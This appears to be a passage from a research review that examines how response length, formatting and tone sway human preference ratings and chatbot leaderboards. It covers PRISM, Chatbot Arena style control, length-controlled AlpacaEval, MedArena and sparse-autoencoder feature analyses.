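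The survey was much less informative about length. A participant's relative priorities, meaning which attributes mattered more to that person than others, had no detectable link to how much that person rewarded length. The raw importance ratings were linked to it, mainly because people who wanted an AI to reflect their values rewarded length less, which the researchers had not expected. Relative priorities did predict which models people preferred, since those who put an attribute first gave higher ratings to models that other participants saw as strong on it. People therefore seem to have some idea of what they want, but asking them about factuality or creativity is a poor way to learn how long an answer they would like.

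The weight on length rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation increase in prompt length, and was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in those where participants could talk about anything. Both patterns make sense if people want longer responses when there is more to cover.

People also differed consistently in how much weight they gave to length. The average weight was 0.23 in units of each person's own rating spread, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers, other things equal. But the weight varied just as much from one conversation to the next for the same person, and six conversations are too few to tell who prefers shorter answers. Using people's comments from their other conversations to help predict which answer they would rate higher raised accuracy by only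 0.13 percentage points, from 65.8%.

### Length after personalised fine-tuning

Two years later, for *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited PRISM participants back to try models trained on the earlier ratings. In blind tests, 530 people talked to four models side by side. One was an ordinary Llama model from Meta. The researchers had trained a second version on everyone's PRISM preferences with DPO, and a third with a personalised form of DPO that also learns a short numerical profile of each user. The fourth had no extra training but received a description of the user in its prompt.

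All four models had instructions to answer in about 50 words, but the two fine-tuned models wrote 297 more characters per conversation than the other two, roughly a third more. The difference was smaller in the first answer, where the fine-tuned models averaged 355 characters, the ordinary model 306 and the prompted model 262. Personalisation does not explain the increase, since the model trained on pooled preferences also wrote more.

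Participants preferred both fine-tuned models to the ordinary one. The table gives each result before and after Kirk and colleagues added response length to the regression. The model rows compare each fine-tuned model with the ordinary one, and the trait rows give the effect of one extra point on a ten-point scale scored by an AI grader.

| Model or trait | First answer chosen (odds ratio) | Conversation ranked best (odds ratio) | Rating (points out of 100) |
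|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fine-tuning | 1.31 → 1.02 | 1.60 → 1.19 | 4.33 → 2.54 |
| Personalised fine-tuning | 1.46 → 1.14 | 1.70 → 1.19 | 5.78 → 3.26 |
| User description in prompt | 0.80 → 0.98 | 0.80 → 1.00 | −3.61 → −1.96 |
| Specificity | 1.57 → 1.28 | 1.55 → 1.33 | 5.68 → 4.88 |
| Sycophancy | 1.15 → 1.10 | 1.31 → 1.18 | 2.73 → 2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking | 1.17 → 1.07 | 1.29 → 1.12 | 1.44 → 1.11 |
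| Opinionatedness | 0.96 → 0.98 | 1.04 → 1.07 | 0.00 → 0.06 |

The first column is the most trustworthy, because people who like a model may keep talking to it and so lengthen the conversation. There, controlling for length almost eliminates both the advantage of pooled fine-tuning and the penalty for the prompted model. The personalised model keeps a small advantage, which Kirk and colleagues take as a sign that personalisation has benefits beyond longer text. They may be right, but the evidence is thin because the two fine-tuned models have the same adjusted odds of ranking best.

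Length is also partly a mediator. Training made the answers longer, so the length-adjusted figures leave out any benefit people got from the extra words.

The trait rows give some support to the idea that people want substance. Specificity, meaning concrete content suited to the user instead of generic advice, remains the strongest of the four traits after the adjustment. But with all four traits held constant, each additional 100 characters in the first answer multiplied the odds of choosing it by 1.57. The extra text may have carried useful content that the specificity score missed, or it may just have made the answer look more thorough.

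### Assertive wording and missed errors

An older experiment shows how a sincere preference can rest on a mistake. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told models to answer either cautiously and uncertainly or authoritatively and persuasively. Crowdworkers who had not seen these instructions marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves.

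The authoritative answers contained more factual errors than the cautious ones, but the crowdworkers noticed fewer of them. In the authoritative answers, the researchers found errors in 24.6% of their sample, while the crowdworkers marked errors in only 2.2%. In the cautious answers, the figures were 12.5% and 7.1%. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which left less room for false statements.

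Quality ratings in the same study had a correlation of 0.68 with perceived assertiveness. They also rose with length until answers became repetitive. Hosking and colleagues note that causation could run either way, because good answers may sound more assertive. The models are old, but the problem does not depend on them, because a person can sincerely prefer a confident answer and would change their mind on learning that it was wrong.

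### A bias to remove or a preference to respect

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often make up a preference on the spot or choose without having one. They offer tests for genuine preferences, which they say tend to stay stable over time, survive changes of wording, predict what people actually choose and fit with their related attitudes.

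The tests that PRISM allows give fairly good evidence that people have real preferences about answer length. The length people asked for in earlier conversations predicted how they rated later answers, and they rewarded length more where a longer answer was more likely to be useful. A careless habit of picking the longer answer probably doesn't explain all of this.

But the PRISM answers were very short, with a median of 57 words. Wanting more than that on a controversial topic is reasonable, and we can't infer much from it about whether someone who picks an 800-word answer over a 400-word one is better off. Elhassan and colleagues interpret the clinicians' choices as a verbosity bias, because longer medical answers often won without being better on the qualities that matter for safety. A mistaken preference there could harm a patient, so the case for correcting it is much stronger.

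The comments also suggest that people want detail more than length. Chen and colleagues' rules count "too vague" and "needs more examples" as requests for a longer answer, but someone who writes this would probably not be happy with the same answer plus two paragraphs of filler. So even if the preference for longer answers is real, a reward model that rewards word count has learned the wrong thing. Experiments that separate information from length can test this more directly.

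A single correction for everyone would also ignore real differences between people and between prompts. Format preferences vary too, with some annotators preferring lists and others paragraphs.

Using a reward model to infer what people want is also risky. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping the chosen and rejected labels in half of the pairs. The swaps left no preferences to learn, yet the models' scores still had a correlation of 0.39 with length.

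### What surveys cannot settle

A survey that asked directly about length would be an improvement, but people often do not know why they chose something. Wu recounts an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, who asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned its position, and they gave reasons based on differences that did not exist.

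Wu then ran a similar test with chatbot answers. Fifty people chose between pairs of responses and explained their choices, but in 200 trials the explanation page displayed the response they had rejected as if they had picked it. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised the swapped-in response as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

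This is good evidence against trusting people's explanations, but weaker evidence against trusting their choices. The explanation page showed only one response, so participants could not compare the two again. Many may have had a good reason for their original choice and forgotten it.

PRISM cannot show whether people know that length affects them. Its participants explained their choices by rating the same seven attributes as in the survey, so they could not give length as a reason on that form. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, 92% of participants agreed that the wishes they had written two years earlier still reflected their preferences. Such stability does not settle the question either, because people can be consistently wrong about themselves.

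A survey also cannot show which preference should count when what people say they want conflicts with what they reward. Someone who asks for short answers and then rates long ones highly may have misjudged their own taste, or the long answers may have impressed them briefly without helping. Researchers would need to measure later outcomes to distinguish these cases, such as whether the person understood the answer or could use it.

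## Adjusting votes and leaderboards by regression

A leaderboard that ranks chatbots by votes can reward style as well as substance. If voters like long answers, a developer can raise a model's rank by making it write more. Several leaderboards therefore use regression to estimate how much length and formatting affect votes, and remove that effect from each model's score.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

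Chatbot Arena ranks models with the Bradley-Terry model, so each model $m$ has a strength $\beta_m$. The strengths come from a logistic regression with one row per vote and one column per model. The row $X_i$ for vote $i$ has a 1 for the model on the left of the screen, a −1 for the model on the right and a 0 for every other model. The regression finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable under

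$$P(\text{left wins}) = \sigma(X_i^\top \beta).$$

LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, added four style columns in August 2024 and explained them in *Does style matter?*. The new columns, $Z_i$, hold the differences between the two answers in token length and in the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The model becomes

$$P(\text{left wins}) = \sigma(X_i^\top \beta + Z_i^\top \gamma),$$

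where $\gamma$ contains one coefficient for each style trait. The regression estimates $\beta$ and $\gamma$ together.

Each difference enters as a share of the two answers' total:

$$\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}.$$

Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this scale, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although both gaps are 20 tokens. LMSYS then rescales each column so that the coefficients can be compared. If one unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, a coefficient is the change in the log-odds of winning when an answer has one standard deviation more of the trait.

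The coefficient for length was 0.249, so between two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer would win 56% of the time. If the model with the longer answer were weaker by 0.3 (an invented figure), it would win 43% of votes at equal length and 49% with the extra length.

The regression can separate length from strength because the same models meet many times and their answers vary in length. If a model wins more often when it writes more, the length coefficient rises. A model that usually writes more than its opponents then loses some of its score.

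| Traits in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length matters far more than formatting here. Leaving length out of the regression more than triples the coefficient for lists. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so the list coefficient then includes some of the effect of length, or of something else associated with length. Each coefficient therefore depends on which other traits are in the regression.

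The adjustment moved some models a long way. The ranks below allow ties, so several models could share sixth place.

| Model | Length only | Formatting only | Both | Both, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 8 | 6 → 11 | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 15 | 6 → 15 | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 5 | 6 → 4 | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 14 | 16 → 8 | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
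| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 6 → 4 | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |

LMSYS lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but its overall rank did not change. Claude 3 Opus gained much more from the formatting adjustment than from the length adjustment, even though length has the larger coefficient. An adjustment's effect on a model depends on the trait's coefficient multiplied by how far the model differs from its rivals on that trait, and Opus probably used unusually little formatting.

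### Emojis and tone

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) extended the regression to emojis and tone. A Gemini model classified the chatbot's tone in each conversation on a five-level scale from very negative to very positive, with instructions to ignore how cheerful or gloomy the topic was.

| Trait | All traits included | Emojis and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.2381 | – |
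| Headings | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold | 0.0135 | – |
| Emojis | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

Length is still more than five times as important as anything else in the table. Emojis make almost no difference once the regression includes tone, so their apparent appeal may come from the cheerful tone of the answers that contain them.

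Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the adjusted ranking, while Claude 3.7, which has a more subdued style, rose. The Llama model's fall is unsurprising, since the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Chen, Chiang and colleagues also report win rates for pairs of tones. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These are raw rates, so they also reflect which models tend to be cheerful and how much those models write. More surprisingly, very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time. They suggest this comes from prompts such as "Roast me", where the user wants harshness. A single coefficient for a tone averages over such prompts and all the others.

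### Current practice on the Arena

The site, now called Arena, still uses style control. According to its *FAQ*, Arena chose the Bradley-Terry model partly because such features are easy to add. The company has released its ranking code, including the extension for the style-controlled leaderboard.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in August 2025 the company switched the default for its search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which does not adjust for style, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. This was sensible, since a coefficient from one kind of task may be wrong for another.

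In May 2026 Arena used the same method to correct for two biases unrelated to style. It had begun turning some chats with a single model into comparisons between two models partway through. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena added a variable for each bias to the regression to keep these effects out of the model scores.

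Small changes in rank deserve little weight. Arena now publishes each model's rank with a rank spread, the range from the best to the worst position that the confidence intervals allow. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. If style control moves a model from sixth to fifth and its spread runs from third to ninth, the move could easily be noise.

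### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval replaces the voters with an AI judge. The tested model answers 805 instructions, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The score is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer.

Dubois and colleagues predict the judge's choice from three terms. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, the probability that $m$ wins is

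$$\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big).$$

The model term is the overall difference in strength. In the length term, $\ell_m-\ell_b$ is the length difference and $s$ is its standard deviation. The tanh function levels off, so a second extra page adds less than the first. A difference of one standard deviation gives 0.76, two give 0.96, and the value cannot exceed 1 however large the difference. The instruction term accounts for the baseline being better at some tasks than at others.

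They first estimate the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of each instruction using all the models, then fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a new model to the leaderboard does not change existing scores.

The length-controlled score is the average win probability over the 805 instructions with the length term set to zero. In an invented example that ignores the instruction term, a model has a strength of −0.4 relative to the baseline and a length coefficient of 0.8, and its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The log-odds are −0.4 + 0.8 × tanh(1) ≈ 0.21, which gives a 55% chance of winning. With the length term at zero, the chance drops to 40%.

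The correction made the benchmark much harder to game by changing answer length. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise or detailed, its raw win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. On the leaderboard, an older version of GPT-4 with short answers gained 20 places, while several open models with long answers lost eight.

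The correction also raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's human rankings from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the evidence for an improvement is only suggestive (p = 0.07). The comparison predates style control, so the human rankings still reflected any preference voters had for longer answers. The higher correlation therefore suggests that the correction brought the AI judge closer to human voters, who seem to have rewarded length less than the judge did, but it does not show that the corrected ranking is free of length bias.

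### How AlpacaEval's correction has held up

Researchers still use the method, although it has known weaknesses. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on training from preferences, reports both the raw and the length-controlled win rate.

Yuan and colleagues, in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), trained a small Llama 3 model to obey word limits and then varied only the limit. Its length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. The low end is about what the original Llama model scored and the high end is close to Mistral Medium's score, so changing the length alone can make the same model look like a better one.

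Some of this range may reflect real differences in quality. The tightest limits were a tenth of the normal ones, and an answer that short may leave out something useful, in which case even a perfect correction would give it a lower score. The experiment does show that the length-controlled rate depends on a model's length instructions as well as on the model itself.

Yuan and colleagues argue that the real problem is ambiguous prompts, because nobody can say how long an answer to "Give me information about Coco Gauff" should be. Each prompt in their alternative benchmark states a word limit, and an answer that exceeds it loses automatically. The limit is the length of the shortest answer from three strong models. That answer is also the opponent, so a model cannot win by writing a longer one.

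The benchmark's ranking of GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B mostly reflects how often each model stays within the word limit. GPT-4o broke the limit on 39% of the prompts and won 35.7% overall, while Llama broke it on 10% and won 38.5%. Among answers within the limit, GPT-4o won about 59% and Llama about 43%.

The regression is also less reliable for models whose answers are almost always longer than the baseline's. If the answers are much longer every time, the length term is nearly constant, and the regression cannot tell whether a model wins because its answers are better or because the judge likes long ones. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression needs both long and short answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval does not check for this. One model trained for that paper wrote 1,883 characters more on average than the model it started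 from, so its length-controlled score may be inaccurate. The paper suggests prompting such models to produce the missing short answers.

Dubois and colleagues created this problem deliberately by cutting most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters. They left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to short length and predicted a high win rate at equal length, so the length-controlled score was 25.9%, compared with a raw score of 3.7%. A penalty on large length coefficients reduced the length-controlled score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw score.

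The same penalty could help a model that is always verbose, because it makes the regression attribute wins to the model's strength before it attributes them to length. Chatbot Arena is less prone to this problem because all its models share one length coefficient, but this assumes extra length is worth the same whichever model writes it.

### SEAL Showdown and MedArena

Two later leaderboards include different traits in the regression. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built into a chat application that occasionally shows users a second answer from another model and asks which they prefer. Wu, Wu and colleagues' *MedArena* (2026) lets clinicians compare models on their own medical questions.

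| Leaderboard | Voters | Traits in the regression | Result for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2024) | Website visitors | Length, headings, bold, lists | 0.249, the largest coefficient |
| SEAL Showdown | Users of a chat application | Length, total Markdown formatting, loading time | Longer answers do better |
| MedArena | Clinicians | Length, headings, bold, lists, citations | 0.118, with a 95% interval from −0.073 to 0.322 |

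In SEAL Showdown's raw data, an answer wins 20% of the time when it is 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival and 67% of the time when it is 2,000 tokens longer. The regression includes terms for style traits and for whether a model was already part of the conversation. With all the style traits included, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. Gemini 2.5 Flash, another verbose model, fell from fifth to eighth.

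OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did not format their answers consistently when Scale AI called them through the API, and Scale AI showed users the raw output. The formatting column partly corrects for this technical problem. Adjusting for formatting alone moved o3 from ninth to fifth, but adjusting for all the traits put it back in ninth.

Loading time is the oddest variable to adjust for. Users preferred answers that took longer to load, and Scale AI proposes that this may be because a wait suggests careful thought. But an answer may also load slowly because the model reasons first, which may improve the answer. Adjusting for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second to seventh. Some of that drop may be a penalty for the thinking itself, so the adjusted ranks are weak evidence about whether thinking helps.

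MedArena had 1,571 votes by November 2025. The preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others, a statistically significant difference. The length coefficient in the regression was not significant, but its interval includes both zero and Chatbot Arena's coefficient of 0.249. The result therefore does not support the conclusion of Wu, Wu and colleagues that length does not contribute meaningfully to perceived quality once other factors are controlled. If the two scales are comparable, MedArena's clinicians may care about length just as much as Chatbot Arena's voters do.

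Bold text had a coefficient of 0.631 and lists had one of −0.399, both statistically significant. Clinicians may like bold text and dislike lists, but the result could also come from how MedArena counts them. It counts a list item wherever an asterisk comes before a space, and bold text in Markdown ends with two asterisks, usually followed by a space. Taken literally, this rule counts much of the bold text as lists too. Two variables that overlap this much can easily get large coefficients with opposite signs.

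The adjustment changed MedArena's ranking only slightly, and the adjusted and unadjusted ratings had a correlation of 0.96. In the paper's detailed table, GPT-4o overtook Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 50 points but stayed second to last. Most ratings are uncertain by at least 35 points in either direction, so the ranking looks stable partly because the data are too imprecise to detect small changes.

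About a tenth of the votes came with a written reason. The most common reason, given in about a third of these votes, was depth and detail. This is at least as consistent with an effect of information as with an effect of length.

### Mediators, curves and missing traits

LMSYS acknowledges that style control is observational. It gives the example of a reasoning question, where explaining the steps can make an answer both longer and better. If voters reward the explanation, the regression may attribute some of that preference to length, and a model that explains its work will then score lower than it should. Dubois and colleagues deliberately remove this part of the effect, which makes sense for a benchmark that developers try to beat, because they can easily pad their models' answers.

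The shape of the length term is another simplification. Chatbot Arena's ratio treats 20 against 40 tokens the same as 500 against 1,000, and AlpacaEval's tanh term levels off for large differences. Both can represent a shrinking benefit from extra length, but not a benefit that turns into a harm once an answer is too long for its prompt. An analyst could add curved terms or fit each type of prompt separately, as Arena's decision about search suggests.

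However, more flexible methods need more data. Dubois and colleagues tried averaging a model's win rate when its answer was longer with its win rate when its answer was shorter, which assumes no particular curve. This agreed slightly less well with human rankings than the regression did (0.95 versus 0.98). It was also much easier to game, since cutting off bad answers raised a model's score by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 under the regression.

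A regression cannot adjust for a trait it omits. Style control did not include tone until 2025, and Chatbot Arena's coefficient for lists shows how a regression can attribute the effect of an omitted trait to one it includes. Studies that adjust sparse autoencoder features for length alone omit even more traits. A good length-adjusted score is therefore not proof that a change to training has worked, since the policy may have replaced length with a trait the regression omits.

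Adjusting for a longer list of traits does help. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict real-world judgements of texts, such as upvotes for stories and acceptances of academic papers. They searched systematically for spurious traits, which predict a judgement without reflecting the quality of the work. For story upvotes, the model ranked a popular story above an unpopular one 79% of the time. Removing the influence of 70 spurious traits lowered this to 74%, and they estimate that it would level off at 73% however many more they found. This suggests that the problem is manageable, at least for that task. But they relied partly on a language model to decide which traits were spurious, so the result depends on how that model assesses quality.

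### A changed question

Even a perfect adjustment measures something different from what the voters judged. Spangher and colleagues note that controlling for traits such as length, topic or genre in their own method "changes our dataset and thus the measurement target". The model then predicts choices given those attributes.

They remove traits in three ways, which changes the question being answered. For very common traits, they fit the model separately within groups, such as stories of similar length. This shows which story of a given length readers prefer, but not whether readers prefer longer stories. They delete surface traits such as signatures and web links from the text, although the people who judged it had seen them. For the remaining traits, they subtract the part of the model's score that those traits predict. If good writers also tend to write longer stories, this also removes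 part of the score that reflects their skill.

Spangher and colleagues regard this as a classical problem in text analysis but still apply the controls. This is reasonable because they want to know how much of people's taste in writing can be put into words, and a model that had only learned to measure length would mislead them.

Whether a leaderboard's raw or style-adjusted rank is more useful depends on how the reader will use the model. GPT-4o-mini ranked sixth on Chatbot Arena before style control and eleventh after it. Sixth place is more relevant to someone who will use the model's default answers, which have the length and formatting that voters liked. A developer who will impose a fixed length and plain text on every model will find eleventh place more useful, but it is only a prediction. Voters never saw GPT-4o-mini write under those rules, and a model told to be brief may drop useful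 content along with the padding.

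## Sparse autoencoders trained on differences between responses

Style control can adjust only for traits that researchers have already chosen to measure. Movva and colleagues instead use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find traits, then estimate how well each one predicts people's choices when the length difference between responses is held fixed.

Movva and colleagues applied this method to seven datasets. These include HH-RLHF, PRISM, Reddit comments with upvotes as labels, and votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). In Community Alignment, people chose among four answers that a single model had written to reflect diverse values. The other two are PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and the preference data for the Tulu 3 models. They removed prompts with an objectively correct answer, such as maths and coding questions, because correctness may decide those votes and text embeddings are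 unlikely to capture it.

### From embeddings to features

The SAE takes the difference between the two responses' embeddings, $e_{r_A} - e_{r_B}$, and rebuilds it from 32 features, about four of which are active for a given pair. The subtraction cancels much of what the two responses share, such as the topic of the prompt.

The training loss is $L = L_8 + L_{32}$, where $L_8$ is the error when the SAE uses only its first eight features and $L_{32}$ is the error when it uses all 32. This pushes the first eight features to capture broad differences, leaving finer differences for the other 24.

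Movva and colleagues tried SAEs with 16 to 128 features. Going from 32 to 128 features lowered the share that were both distinct and well described from 39% to 29%, and did not improve predictions of people's choices. The larger SAE still found more traits, with 72 distinct features for Community Alignment against 24 for the 32-feature SAE. An analyst looking for a rare stylistic trait might therefore prefer the larger one.

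On average, about 20 of the 32 features had descriptions that passed the fidelity test, in which a second model applies each description to 300 new pairs. When Movva and colleagues replaced the SAE with principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising many numbers with a few, only about five of 32 passed.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues call a trait a measurable preference if it varies between the two responses in a pair, and an expressed preference if it predicts which response people choose. If both responses in every pair contain a list, the dataset cannot show whether people like lists, however many votes it has. The 128-token limit in Bansal and colleagues' data similarly restricted what researchers could learn about length from the votes.

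A developer can check which preferences a dataset will be able to measure before paying annotators, because the check doesn't require votes. PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed participants to start a conversation about values, but the model responses in the two datasets vary in different ways. PRISM's responses come from 21 models and differ in style, tone and whether the model answers at all. Community Alignment's responses differ more in topic and values, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options.

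A trait that seldom differs between responses can still strongly affect which one people prefer when it does differ. Responses in Community Alignment are fairly consistent in style, yet the dataset's largest expressed preference concerns formatting.

This stage would also be a good time to check how strongly each feature correlates with the difference in length between the responses. If a feature is positive almost every time response A is longer, no later regression will separate its effect from that of length very well. Movva and colleagues do not report these correlations.

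### The regression and the change in win rate

To find the expressed preferences, Movva and colleagues fit a separate logistic regression for each feature $j$:

$$\Pr(y=1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma x).$$

Here $y=1$ means response A won, $z_j$ is the feature's activation, and $x$ is the word count of A minus that of B. Both $z_j$ and $x$ are measured in standard deviations, so $\beta_j$ is the change in the log-odds that A wins when the feature increases by one standard deviation. Like partial correlation, the regression measures only the part of the feature's association with winning that a linear length term cannot explain.

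Log-odds are hard to picture, so they also report a change in win rate. For this they replace the activation with its sign, $D$, which is 1 if response A has more of the feature and 0 if response B does. They leave out pairs in which the feature is inactive. For each of the $n$ remaining pairs, they compare the predicted chance that A wins under the two values of $D$, and average the results:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j+\gamma x_i)-\sigma(\alpha+\gamma x_i)\big].$$

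Suppose $\alpha=-0.4$, $\beta_j=0.8$ and $\gamma=0.5$, and there are three pairs.

| Length of A relative to B | A wins if B has the feature | A wins if A has it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation shorter | 28.9% | 47.5% | 18.6 points |
| Equal | 40.1% | 59.9% | 19.7 points |
| One standard deviation longer | 52.5% | 71.1% | 18.6 points |

The average change of 19 points is the gap in win rate between having more of the feature than the other response and having less of it. Because Movva and colleagues randomise which response is A, a change of +19 points means that the response with more of the feature wins about 59.5% of the time, other things equal. That is 9.5 points above an even contest, half the reported figure.

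### Formatting and conversational filler

On LMArena, Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold text) is associated with a 19-point increase in win rate. On Community Alignment, writing in prose instead of bullet points is associated with a 48-point decrease, so the prose response wins about 26% of the time.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (points) | Pairs with the feature active |
|---|---|---|---|
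| LMArena | Markdown headings, lists and bold | +19 | 45% |
| Community Alignment | Prose, not lists | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Prose without an outline or letter template | −35 | 10% |
| Tulu | No Markdown formatting | −13 | 13% |
| HH-RLHF | Generic closing question, such as "Anything else?" | +8 | 9% |

The LMArena figure is much larger than the formatting effects in Chatbot Arena's own style control, where the coefficients for headings, lists and bold text add up to 0.074. If those coefficients are per standard deviation, an answer that went from one standard deviation below its rival on all three to one above would change its win rate by less than four percentage points. The two analyses use different votes and measure formatting differently, but the gap probably arises mainly because style control also estimates each model's strength. If stronger models use more Markdown,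 the formatting effect in Movva and colleagues' regression will include some of the effect of model strength.

One model wrote all the answers in Community Alignment, so differences between models cannot explain the result, but differences in content might. People in that dataset also strongly preferred concrete, practical suggestions to answers that turned the question into an ethical or philosophical one (+36 points). If practical suggestions tend to come as lists, the two effects overlap.

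The evidence on filler is mixed. HH-RLHF's annotators tended to choose responses that ended with a generic question, but a plain offer of help made almost no difference (+1). On LMArena, a feature described as omitting pleasantries has a change of +5 points, while one described as avoiding commentary and small talk has a change of −6. Only seven of LMArena's 22 well-described features significantly predict votes, so small effects like these may be noise.

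Movva and colleagues caution that they cannot be sure any of these features cause people's choices. Their example concerns sustainability rather than length. Responses that emphasise sustainability do badly on Community Alignment (−34 points), even though three quarters of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. In the paper's examples, sustainability was irrelevant to the user's request. One user wanted stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response recommended renting or thrift shopping.

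A reward model can learn such a link whether or not it is causal. Movva and colleagues tested this with refusals, which LMArena voters strongly disliked (−31 points). A reward model trained on the original votes scored 8.9% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. When they swapped the chosen and rejected labels in the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal activations before training, the score rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other tests. This is good evidence that researchers can use a feature to find the pairs responsible for a reward model's behaviour. They did not repeat the test with Markdown.

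### Annotators who prefer paragraphs

Annotators disagree about lists more than about any other feature in Community Alignment. Movva and colleagues give each annotator their own coefficient for a feature and assume that these coefficients are normally distributed. For the feature "prose instead of lists", the coefficients have a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42. The next most divisive features have standard deviations of 0.22.

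Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. This is roughly the share of the bell curve above zero, not a count of people who consistently chose paragraphs, so it depends on the curve having the right shape. The finding that lists are unusually divisive is more secure. When they split the annotators into two halves and ranked the features by how much annotators disagreed within each half, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.77.

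They also fitted a separate coefficient for each person's preference for paragraphs, using up to 16 of that person's conversations, and kept every other coefficient the same for everyone. This improved predictions of the person's other choices by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but it required very little data, and the method lets a developer adapt formatting to each user without also adapting political content.

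### How well the features predict choices

Movva and colleagues measure prediction quality by AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen pair won by response A gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen pair won by response B. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Dataset | SAE features | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.716 |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 |
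| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.672 | 0.766 |

The SAE does impressively well on LMArena for a method with about four active features per pair, but on HH-RLHF it misses most of what the reward model can predict. This may be partly because the SAE's input does not include the prompt. When Movva and colleagues added prompt-response interaction terms to a simple classifier that uses the full embeddings, its AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674.

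These figures do not show how much of the prediction comes from meaning, because the regression uses only the SAE features, and some of those carry information about length. Movva and colleagues do not include a model that uses only the word counts, which would be a useful comparison.

They also compared the features with the reasons Community Alignment's annotators gave for their choices. An AI judge matched the reason to at least one of the pair's four active features in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for four random inactive features. So the features often correspond to something the annotator noticed, although people's stated reasons are not very reliable.

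### Without the length control

Movva and colleagues write that controlling for length is optional, and that without it "length-like" features emerge as expressed preferences. They give no figures for this, and the appendix they cite compares two embedding models and two random seeds. The first version of their paper, from October 2025, contains neither the claim nor a run without the control.

The claim is still very plausible, because this is ordinary confounding. Suppose a feature has no effect itself but comes with about one standard deviation of extra length, which adds 0.3 to the log-odds of winning. The feature's estimated change in win rate would be about +15 points without the length term and close to zero with it.

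"Emerge" is slightly misleading here because the SAE learns its features before the regression uses any votes. The same features exist with or without the control, and only their estimated effects change.

Length-like features also remain expressed preferences in several datasets with the control in place.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (points) | Pairs with the feature active |
|---|---|---|---|
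| HH-RLHF | Verbose, detailed response | +2 | 25% |
| LMArena | Brief response with no extra explanation | −1 | 25% |
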